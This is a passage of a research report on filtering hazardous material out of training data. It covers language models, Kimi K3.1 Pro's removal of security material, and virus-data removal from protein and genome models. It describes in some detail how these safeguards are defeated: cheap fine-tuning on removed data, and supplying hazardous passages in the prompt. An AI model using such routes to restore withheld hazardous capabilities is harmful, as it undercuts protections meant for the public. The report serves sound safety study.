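O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the protection by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and added the results to the last phase of training. The models became slightly slower to relearn the subject, but they often scored higher on the hazard test before any relearning. The team suspect that even false biology taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better. Leaving the papers out was at least as good a defence as replacing them with false ones, and much simpler.

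### Hazardous text supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how filtered models handle hazardous text in a prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts from biology papers and had a language model write a question about each one that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

Adding circuit breaking changed this. It interferes with the model's handling of the subject wherever the text comes from, so models with both safeguards resisted answering even with the answer in front of them. The two methods have nearly opposite weaknesses:

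| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen sample questions and answers in the prompt | Helps, but less than circuit breaking | Helps more |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous papers | Holds through 10,000 steps | Gives way far sooner |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | Unaffected | Quickly lost |
| A passage containing the answer | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tuning and then a passage | Fails | Fails |

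None of the safeguards the team tried withstood the attack in the last row, including filtering combined with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning probably removes the circuit breaking, leaving a filtered model that can still get the missing information from the passage.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the user lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a beginner with fifty technical papers and no idea how they fit together, because language models are good at explaining and combining texts. Rathi and Radford argue that a model that first encounters a subject in a prompt will have to reason about it at length, which gives a monitoring system more reasoning to check, though this doesn't help with downloaded copies.

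### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a web page about genetically modified crops includes two sentences on edible vaccines, a filter that works on whole documents has to either keep those sentences or remove the whole page. Keeping them is risky because a model can learn from a few passages scattered through other material. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents, but the model still learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

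Rathi and Radford therefore labelled single tokens. Labelling millions of words by hand was impractical, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject. They chose 600 features with medical descriptions. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features strongly. Neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated even one weakly, so the label covered all of "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter".

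Running this tool over an entire corpus would have taken far too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, depending on the sentence.

There are two ways to filter a token the classifier has flagged. With loss masking, the model still reads the token, but training never adjusts the weights to predict it. With removal, a placeholder replaces the token, so the model never sees it. Loss masking keeps sentences whole, but the model may still learn something about medical words from reading them. Removal avoids that risk but leaves gaps in the text.

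Token removal and document filtering both worked better as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering.

The 7,000-fold figure is probably less exact than it sounds. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using amounts of compute that spanned roughly two orders of magnitude. A 7,000-fold slowdown is well beyond that range, so the figure seems to depend on extending the trend for unfiltered models to sizes smaller than any they trained. It also describes how well a model predicts the next token in medical articles, which is different from giving useful advice.

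Their other tests support the same conclusion, though. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored near chance. In free-form answers to common health questions, the models trained with token filtering were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as a kind of bacteria. Filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but not in other subjects. In smaller models trained with filters of different strictness, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical performance.

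A token filter probably removes fewer unlisted hazards by accident, because it leaves the rest of each paper in place.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

The answer about bone cysts also shows that a model without medical knowledge may still give confident, wrong answers to medical questions, so a developer will usually want it to decline such questions. Some researchers had expected filtering to make declining harder, reasoning that a model must understand a subject to recognise it.

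Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

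Their explanation is that a model trained with token filtering only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In line with this, filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore get a model to refuse all of medicine, but would find it hard to make it refuse one branch and attempt another.

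Document filtering looked less effective when the same models were tested with a relearning attack. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues, by measuring how much medical text it took to restore each model. At the largest size, restoring the model took about 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, about 3 times as much after loss masking, and only about 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

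O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering, which doesn't necessarily conflict with Rathi and Radford's result. They removed a narrow subject with a filter that missed very little, and compared filtering with circuit breaking. Rathi and Radford removed all of medicine, using a threshold chosen by F1, and required a full return to the unfiltered model's level. Still, the tenfold figure looks more like the result for one careful filter than a property of document filtering in general.

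Filtering could become more or less effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that its benefit might eventually reverse if very large models can learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that slip through. They recommend tests on models above 7 billion parameters, still a small fraction of the size of the largest open-weight models of 2026.

### Facts, tendencies and skills

Filtering has worked better against factual knowledge than against tendencies, such as using abusive language or going along with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered unsafe text as the first step of a broader training method. They and another team found that models trained on cleaner text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered text, even after safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues then attacked some of the filtered models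 from *Safety Pretraining* by fine-tuning them, the models did not consistently resist better than unfiltered ones.

Both teams had proposed that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this holds for tendencies but not for facts. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily work it out. But it can still form an insult from words it learned in polite text.

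Skills are a third case, and there is less published evidence on them. Writing software and breaking into it draw on much of the same knowledge, so a blocklist meant to remove one skill will also remove material needed for the other.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, ran into this problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Moonshot found that the model's ability to attack software kept rising during training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the rise to two sources. One was security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between most of pretraining and fine-tuning. The other was a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds.

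Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks. It then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model receives the program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has to make the program run commands of the attacker's choice. Within three attempts, a version trained with the security material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

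The drop looks a little larger when measured in other ways. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The model also had three tries at each task, which makes the drop look smaller than it would with one try. If every task were equally hard and the tries independent, success on a single try would have fallen from about 54% to about 43%. But the released model can still exploit most of the flaws in the test.

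Several things could explain why so much remained, and they may all be true at once.

One is that Moonshot AI removed the material only after pretraining. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3. The models in the three experiments were trained from random weights, but K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it probably retained whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining.

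General coding ability probably explains more. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the older K3 solved 33.3% of the same tasks. The new training would have raised this by 57.2 points without the removal and raised it by 47.7 points with it, about five-sixths as much. Most of the improvement therefore came from training that Moonshot did not class as security material. Finding a flaw in a large program takes patience, careful reading of code and repeated testing, and Moonshot was deliberately training its model in all three.

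The test also gives the model much of the information that a filter would remove. A model given the source code and a hint doesn't need to have learned about the flaw in training, just as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* didn't need to have learned the contents of an abstract they were given. This is hardly a fault in the test, because real attackers can often get the source code too.

An allowlist might not have done much better. A company that wants a coding assistant would put programming, debugging and testing on its list, and those abilities seem to have raised the score to 81%. Only a much narrower list, such as one limited to building web pages, would plausibly exclude them, and few customers for a general coding model would accept that limit.

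Moonshot's aim, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), was to avoid a release that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, not to bring the score close to zero. On Moonshot's test, a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, and Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. By that standard, 81% is a success. But it is a weak standard for safety, because the level of hacking ability it allows rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

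The data removal also has to provide more of the protection than it would in a closed product. When British and American government testers examined the older K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, according to NIST. Anyone can now download K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and fine-tune it on the security material that Moonshot left out.

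### What other developers disclose

Moonshot's figures are still unusually informative, because they compare the same model with and without the removal. Several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, how it was done or how it affected the model.

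This matters more as developers begin to rely on filtering. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that some have cited it as a justification for releasing their weights. Whether it justifies a release depends on details that a one-line statement leaves out. A filter applied before pretraining gives a different kind of protection from one applied in the last stage, and a fact is easier to withhold than a skill. A buyer or regulator could reasonably ask for the two numbers that Moonshot published, and also for the model's score after someone has fine-tuned it on the missing material, which Moonshot did not publish.

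## Removing virus data from biological sequence models

Developers have also filtered the training data of biological sequence models, which learn from proteins or DNA. A protein is a chain of about 20 kinds of amino acids, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. To train a protein model, developers hide some of the letters and adjust the model's weights until it predicts the hidden letters well. A genome model learns similarly from the four letters of DNA, often by predicting the next letter.

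Biological sequence models can estimate how plausible a sequence is, but they can't explain a laboratory method in words. Their estimates help researchers judge whether a mutation will damage a protein. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that its genome model, Evo 2, was over 90% accurate at separating harmless mutations in a breast cancer gene from potentially harmful ones. The same ability might help someone design a more dangerous virus.

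Viruses are unusually easy to put on a blocklist because public databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, and biologists have already sorted viruses into families. A developer can remove every family that has a member known to infect humans, without judging any sequence individually. Deciding whether a web page concerns bioweapons, by contrast, takes a classifier and a threshold. Removing whole families also excludes any viruses in them that nobody has recognised as dangerous.

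The records still have gaps. When Maiwald and colleagues built their filters for protein models, they added nine entries from government control lists by hand because the database search failed to match them. They also added three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record. Some proteins from other organisms closely resemble viral ones, so a model might learn something about viruses from sequences with no viral label.

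### What the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

Evo 2 is an open-weight model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, and the chip company Nvidia. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe leaving out from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). They did this to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease, and they kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria.

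Checks by Evo 2's developers suggested that the exclusion had worked. The model predicted the excluded kind of sequence poorly, its scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory results, and the proteins it generated from those viruses were close to random. But the developers warned that further training might get around the exclusion.

EvolutionaryScale used a somewhat wider removal list for the open version of ESM3, a protein model. According to the company's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, it removed virus data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

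Such precautions are uncommon. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of biological models that are not large language models.

In 2025, two groups tested the exclusion of virus data from Evo 2 by fine-tuning its 7-billion-parameter version on public virus sequences. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the model quickly learned to predict sequences from close relatives of the viruses in the new data, but improved much less, or not at all, on more distant relatives. Its predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins came close to those of ESM-2, an older protein model whose developers had not removed viruses. The team could also extract a similar amount of information from Evo 2's internal activity without retraining it, so the original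 checks had missed some of the information the model already contained. But the predictions agreed only modestly with laboratory results, and the team did not think they showed a real-world threat.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found a weaker recovery. They tested whether the fine-tuned model could predict one trait of a virus absent from all its training data. The model scored 0.59 and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

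Neither group could measure what share of the lost ability had returned, because they had no version of Evo 2 trained with the viruses left in.

### The ESM-2 filtering study

Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison for proteins in a study that AISI published in October 2026. They trained their own versions of ESM-2 from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The full training set held about 49.5 million protein sequences, and each filter removed a different part of it:

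| What the filter removed | Share of sequences removed |
|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 0.88% |
| All viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |

The largest model was trained only on the full set and with the two broadest filters. All the models were then given three kinds of test.

The first test was the training exercise, predicting hidden amino acids, on proteins held back from training. Filtering made models of every size worse at this on viral proteins. In the second, the models ranked mutations by their effect, and the team compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Filtering lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, with no clear drop in smaller models.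 The third test was to predict which amino acids from distant parts of the chain touch when a protein folds. Removing all viruses from the training data lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in the three largest models.

The losses grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between the smallest and largest models, the mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter and by only 0.071 with all viruses removed. On other proteins, the gains were almost equal, at 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering barely changed how well the models predicted hidden amino acids in non-viral proteins, and the two largest models became slightly better at predicting contacts in those proteins.

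Most of the loss in predicting hidden amino acids was on viruses that infect humans. This is only partly reassuring, because the group with the largest loss excludes the pathogens on government control lists, which the team counted separately. That group consists mostly of retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viruses, retroviruses accounted for about 77% of the loss among families with enough sequences to measure. Performance on the mutation test barely fell for the family that includes influenza.

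A filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models predicted retroviruses better than any other viral family. Protein models are generally weak on viruses. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* reports that ESM-2 predicts the effects of mutations less well for viral proteins than for proteins from cells. A small drop in performance after filtering may therefore mean that the unfiltered model already predicted viruses poorly, rather than that the filter failed.

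Broader filters worked better, with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest and caused about 1.6 times the loss on viral proteins. It did not measurably worsen predictions for other proteins. A developer whose users don't study viruses therefore has little reason to choose the narrow filter.

### Restoring the lost performance

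The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed. This restored almost all of the models' performance on viral proteins at every size, with less than half a percent as many tokens as in pretraining. Fine-tuning cost between $47 and $79 in compute for the largest model and about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model. The models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their gain on viral ones.

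Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding the sequences, which is reasonable because most of the relevant data are public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that this kind of filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them.

Legitimate researchers fine-tune on viruses too. Biohub's *ESM3* describes how the vaccine maker BioNTech and the AI company InstaDeep trained an earlier ESM model on coronavirus spike proteins to look for risky variants. They flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A developer who releases the weights can't allow this work while preventing an attacker from fine-tuning the model in a similar way.

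The study's limits could make filtering look either weaker or stronger than it is. The team trained each model only once, and for less time than the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have produced a larger gap. An attacker might find a method that takes fewer resources than the fine-tuning the team tried. All three tests measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how much biological risk a given level of skill implies.

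### Why filtering seemed to last longer in language models

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered language models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, which sounds much better than a safeguard that fails for $80. But the two attacks used similar amounts of computing. A common estimate of training cost is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes an estimated 13 billion billion operations, or about the same as the 14 to 24 billion billion used to restore the largest protein model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100, if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. The true cost could be higher, because O'Brien and colleagues reported that the model resisted retraining up to 305 million tokens, but did not report a full recovery at that point.

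Maiwald and colleagues didn't test any safeguards added after pretraining. In language models, filtering outlasted such safeguards, so it may still be the most durable option for protein models.

Model size probably explains some of the remaining difference. The cost of recovery rose three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If it kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with 40 billion parameters would cost only about $1,000. The largest protein model was also nearly half the size of the language models in *Deep Ignorance*, so size can't explain a very large gap.

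The narrowness of the task may matter more. Fine-tuning a protein model on viruses uses the same task as pretraining, and the first test measures performance on that task. A language model trained to predict the text of scientific papers, by contrast, has to recall particular facts to answer exam questions. Protein models can also apply what they learned from other proteins to viral ones. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral mutations. There was less transfer in pretraining, where filtering out one set of virus families had little effect on performance for the remaining families.

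The most important difference in practice is probably how easy the missing data is to obtain. Someone attacking a filtered language model has to find hazardous text and select the useful parts, which may take expertise. Protein sequences come in a standard format with the organism's name attached, so an attacker can easily collect the viral sequences again using the same labels that developers used to remove them.

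### Training only on approved organisms

An allowlist for a sequence model could name approved organisms or protein families. *GENERator* (2025) describes something close to an organism allowlist, a genome model trained only on eukaryotic sequences, with no bacteria or viruses. The model's developers restricted the data to keep it biologically coherent, not for safety.

The two kinds of list would differ most on sequences of unknown origin. Researchers often sequence all the genetic material in a sample of soil or seawater without identifying every organism in it. A blocklist of virus families would leave an unlabelled viral sequence from such a sample in the training data, unless the developer also checked for resemblance to known viruses. An allowlist of organisms would remove it, along with every other unlabelled sequence, which could mean losing much of the training data. According to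 Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, data from such mixed samples made up 64% of the first-stage training set for ESMC, a more recent protein model.

Data from approved organisms also includes some viral material. Bacterial genomes contain DNA from viruses that have inserted themselves, and Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 had learned to recognise these stretches. What a model learns from approved proteins may also carry over to viral ones. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* reports that further training on human proteins alone improved several models more on viral proteins than on other non-human ones. But the models learned from one another during this training, and some had already seen viruses, so the gain doesn't show that a model could learn about viral proteins from human ones alone. A list of approved protein families could be more restrictive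 than a list of organisms. A company designing enzymes for detergents, for example, could include only the families it needs, but the model would miss whatever it would have learned from the others.

Neither a list of what to keep nor a list of what to remove would do much against someone who has the missing data. The broadest filter in the ESM-2 study, which removed all viruses and anything similar, already comes close to an allowlist of cellular organisms, and the recovery for under $80 started from a model trained with that filter. Fine-tuning supplies the missing sequences whether a developer excluded them by name or by default.

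A much narrower allowlist might make an attacker's work harder by leaving the model worse at modeling proteins in general. But an attacker could start from a different model, so the narrow list would mainly inconvenience scientists who wanted to use the restricted one. The original ESM-2 is publicly available, and *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents a model built specifically for virology.

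Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Data controls come too late for sequences that anyone can already download, but they could work for newly discovered viruses or unpublished laboratory measurements. The ESM-2 results give this some support, because the models predicted a virus family well when trained on its sequences but did not readily generalize to it from other families.

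## Building a training corpus only from approved material

A developer that pretrains its own language model can use an allowlist to build an approved corpus. The developer starts with an empty training set and adds only material that meets a stated rule.

For the medical company, the work might run in this order:

1. State the intended uses, such as explaining symptoms, checking drug doses and interpreting test results.
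2. Choose a rule for inclusion that a second person could apply in the same way, such as "clinical guidelines, drug labels and medical textbooks".
3. Collect the material that meets the rule.
4. Audit a sample of what the rule admitted, looking for hazards.
5. Add enough general text for the model to learn ordinary language.
6. Train the model.
7. Test it on the intended uses and on the hazards it shouldn't know about.

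A random audit can easily miss rare problems. If reviewers read n random documents and find none hazardous, they can be 95% confident that hazardous documents make up less than about 3/n of the collection. After 3,000 clean documents, that limit is 0.1%, so a collection of 3.8 million medical articles could still contain about 3,800 hazardous ones. A developer should therefore probably also run a keyword blocklist over the approved material and have specialists read whatever it flags.

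Developers have mostly built approved corpora for reasons other than safety, such as avoiding copyright disputes, raising test scores or studying the past. They still give a good idea of what material each kind of approval rule lets in and how capable the resulting models are.

| Rule for inclusion | What someone has to check | Hazards it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Which library, journal or website the text came from | Anything a trusted source has published |
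| Licence | Whether the owner allows free reuse | Any hazard in openly licensed text, including much recent science |
| Quality score | Whether a classifier rates the text highly | Clear, well-written explanations of dangerous subjects |
| Date of writing | When the text was written | Everything known before the cutoff, plus later text with a wrong date |
| Synthetic text from listed topics | Which topics a language model writes about | Hazards within those topics, plus anything the writing model adds |

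Only the rule for synthetic text deals directly with subject matter.

### Openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used the first two rules together in *The Common Pile v0.1*, an eight-terabyte collection from 30 sources. They accepted text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They left out several existing datasets because they didn't trust the licence labels.

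To find openly licensed web pages, the team searched 52 snapshots of the web for Creative Commons markers. The search also picked up pages where the licence covered only a picture, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those that licensed everything they published. Checking for hazards would be harder, because web pages don't carry labels for hazardous content.

Openly licensed text contains a lot of science, partly because of open-access requirements. After cleaning, the Common Pile had 3.8 million articles from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical research. It also had a separate set of about 6 million research papers. Roughly 39% of these concerned medicine and 24% concerned biology, with some counted under both.

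The proportions used in training raised the share of science further. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each large source and gave more weight to the sources that produced better test scores. The separate set of research papers made up 10% of the cleaned text but 27% of what the final models read, because training went through it six times. The PubMed articles fell from 8% to under 4%, but the two sets together still rose from 18% to 31%. The team used classifiers trained on toxic online comments to remove abusive text from many sources, but not from these two.

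They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The 1-trillion-token model averaged 54.7 over 11 tests of knowledge, common sense and coding. Five web-trained models from 2023, of the same size and with similar training budgets, averaged between 48.6 and 54.5. But Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3.

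Comma's weakest results were in everyday common sense. On HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an ordinary situation will continue, the first Comma model scored 62.6, against 76.2 for Meta's first Llama model. It beat Llama on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, by 42.4 to 34.8. Kandpal and colleagues point to research linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which are scarce in their collection. Compared with the web, the licence rule excluded a lot of harmless everyday writing and kept a great deal of science. A rule designed to exclude hazards would keep most of that everyday writing and exclude some of the science.

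### Educational web pages

A quality score can have a similar effect. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started with FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages containing 15 trillion tokens. They had a version of Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept only the pages that the classifier scored 3 or higher. The resulting corpus, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens.

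In a test with models of 1.71 billion parameters, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A developer might well choose FineWeb-Edu for these gains without thinking about hazards.

Penedo and colleagues tried to stop the ratings from favouring very technical pages by prompting Llama to focus on school-level knowledge. The corpus was still closer to academic writing. Models trained on it tended to predict research papers better than models trained on FineWeb, while the FineWeb models did better on general web pages and social media. Even a perfect classifier of educational value would accept a clear lesson on how viruses infect cells.

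Rathi and Radford chose FineWeb-Edu for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* because it had enough biomedical text. They needed models that knew some medicine to measure its removal, and even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on the relevant tests after training on plain FineWeb. In effect, they applied an allowlist for educational text and then a blocklist of medical tokens.

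A rule like this changes a subject's share of the corpus as follows:

new share = old share × (share of the subject's text that passes / share of all text that passes)

About 8.7% of FineWeb's tokens passed. Suppose that 30% of the biomedical text did (an invented figure). The corpus would then contain 70% less biomedical text than before, but the subject's share of the corpus would be about 3.5 times as high. A developer training on a fixed number of tokens would therefore train its model on about 3.5 times as much biomedical text, and could still truthfully describe its data as carefully selected.

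### Text from before a cutoff date

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text came from books in Harvard Library's collections.

A cutoff date excludes all later discoveries without anyone having to list them. A 1913 cutoff, for example, excludes nuclear fission, nerve agents and genetic engineering. It doesn't exclude older hazards such as phosgene and nitroglycerine, and it does exclude antibiotics, so it's no use to the medical company. It is useful for research, though, because it's clear which discoveries the model shouldn't have read about. Luo and colleagues mention using such a model for an "Einstein test", which here would check whether it can reach a later discovery from earlier science. Such a model could also help measure how often a language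 model infers a hazard that its training data leave out.

Some later text still entered the corpus. A journal's recorded date can be the year the series began, so volumes printed decades after 1913 met the rule. The researchers traced answers about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such volumes.

They then asked the model about 1,168 events after the cutoff. One fine-tuned version showed real knowledge of 0.6% of them, counting answers that got the year wrong. By the same standard, it knew only 20.3% of the 576 events before the cutoff, so its recall of excluded events was about 3% of its recall of permitted ones. A more capable model could reveal more from the same leak. Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff, correctly identifies the US president in 1936.

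Fine-tuning could also have brought in modern knowledge, because developers often use a current model to write the example conversations. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues applied a second allowlist to individual words, accepting a reply only if its words came from a historical source passage or a short list of function words such as "the". Developers using any other approved corpus also have to vet their fine-tuning data, or the model may learn from it what the corpus left out.

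The historical models are much weaker than current ones. The table gives percentages of correct answers, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | ARC, easier questions | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 36.1 |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 48.8 |
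| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 65.9 |

Some of the gap comes from the language of the tests. When HellaSwag questions on timeless subjects were rewritten in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0.

### Synthetic text from listed topics

A developer can also choose the topics first and have an existing model write the training text. As *BeyondWeb* (2025) recounts, the TinyStories project showed in 2023 that small models could learn from scratch on text that larger models had written. Microsoft's phi series applied the idea to more practical models. The 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1.5 trained mostly on synthetic textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. But later phi models again included selected web text, according to *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the AI company Pleias and several universities.

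That paper presents SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens. Its main topic list is 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 50,000 of which are on the list of vital articles that Wikipedia's editors choose for their importance. One model writes questions about each passage, and another writes answers using the passage and a related one. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer. Training on these examples could reduce the confident, wrong answers seen in filtered models.

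SYNTH's main model, with about 600 million parameters, scored 4.7 points lower than the similar-sized Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points lower on open-ended ones. The Qwen model had trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. The SYNTH models did considerably worse on some tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

When interim tests revealed gaps, the developers added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry to the topic list. This was sensible for a general model, but a safety reviewer might not expect low test scores to be enough to add a dual-use subject. A list of important topics will also naturally include nuclear physics, and the main model answered 45% of the questions in NuclearQA, a test of nuclear knowledge, compared with 53% for Qwen.

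The writing model is another possible source of hazards because it has usually learned from the open web and may add details that aren't in the source passage. SYNTH reduces this risk by tying each answer to real text, but an auditor would still need to check the generated text as well as the topic list. A synthetic corpus can also conflict with a licence rule. Kandpal and colleagues avoided AI-written text because it's unclear whether someone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed material.

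Purely synthetic text has performed less well in other experiments. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks were notably worse at predicting varied real text than models trained on web pages. Used alone, rewritten web pages did no better than the originals. But with large amounts of training data, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than web text alone.

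This doesn't necessarily contradict the SYNTH results. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, whereas the SYNTH comparison used questions and answers. They also used simpler methods to generate their synthetic text. Their best mixture doesn't fit an allowlist well, because two-thirds of it is unvetted web text. A developer could try replacing that part with approved human writing, though there would be less to choose from.

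### Lost volume and breadth

An old rule of thumb recommends about 20 training tokens for each parameter. Dividing the size of each corpus by 20 gives a rough idea of the largest model it can support without repetition:

| Corpus | Tokens | Parameters at 20 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, before selection | 15 trillion | 750 billion |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 65 billion |
| Common Pile, after cleaning | about 460 billion | 23 billion |
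| SYNTH | almost 80 billion | 4 billion |
| TypewriterLM's corpus | 54 billion | 2.7 billion |
| PubMed articles in the Common Pile | 37 billion | 1.8 billion |

These sizes are generous by current standards. Qwen3 8B trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the whole cleaned Common Pile would be enough to train a model of only about 100 million parameters.

Developers can train on the same text several times, but the benefit shrinks with each repetition. The 2-trillion-token version of Comma was trained on some sources up to 16 times, and Kandpal and colleagues think this probably limited its performance.

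Stricter rules can also leave much less text for training. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens with a minimum score of 3 and would have 5.4 trillion with a minimum of 2, so the extra point removes about three-quarters of the text. Tightening a safety rule might cause a similar loss, though the amount would depend on the rule.

The supply of approved text varies by subject and language. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, far smaller than the English corpus used to train TypewriterLM. Nobody can write more text from that period, but the amount of openly licensed text is still growing. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, so selecting text by licence also brings in recent discoveries.

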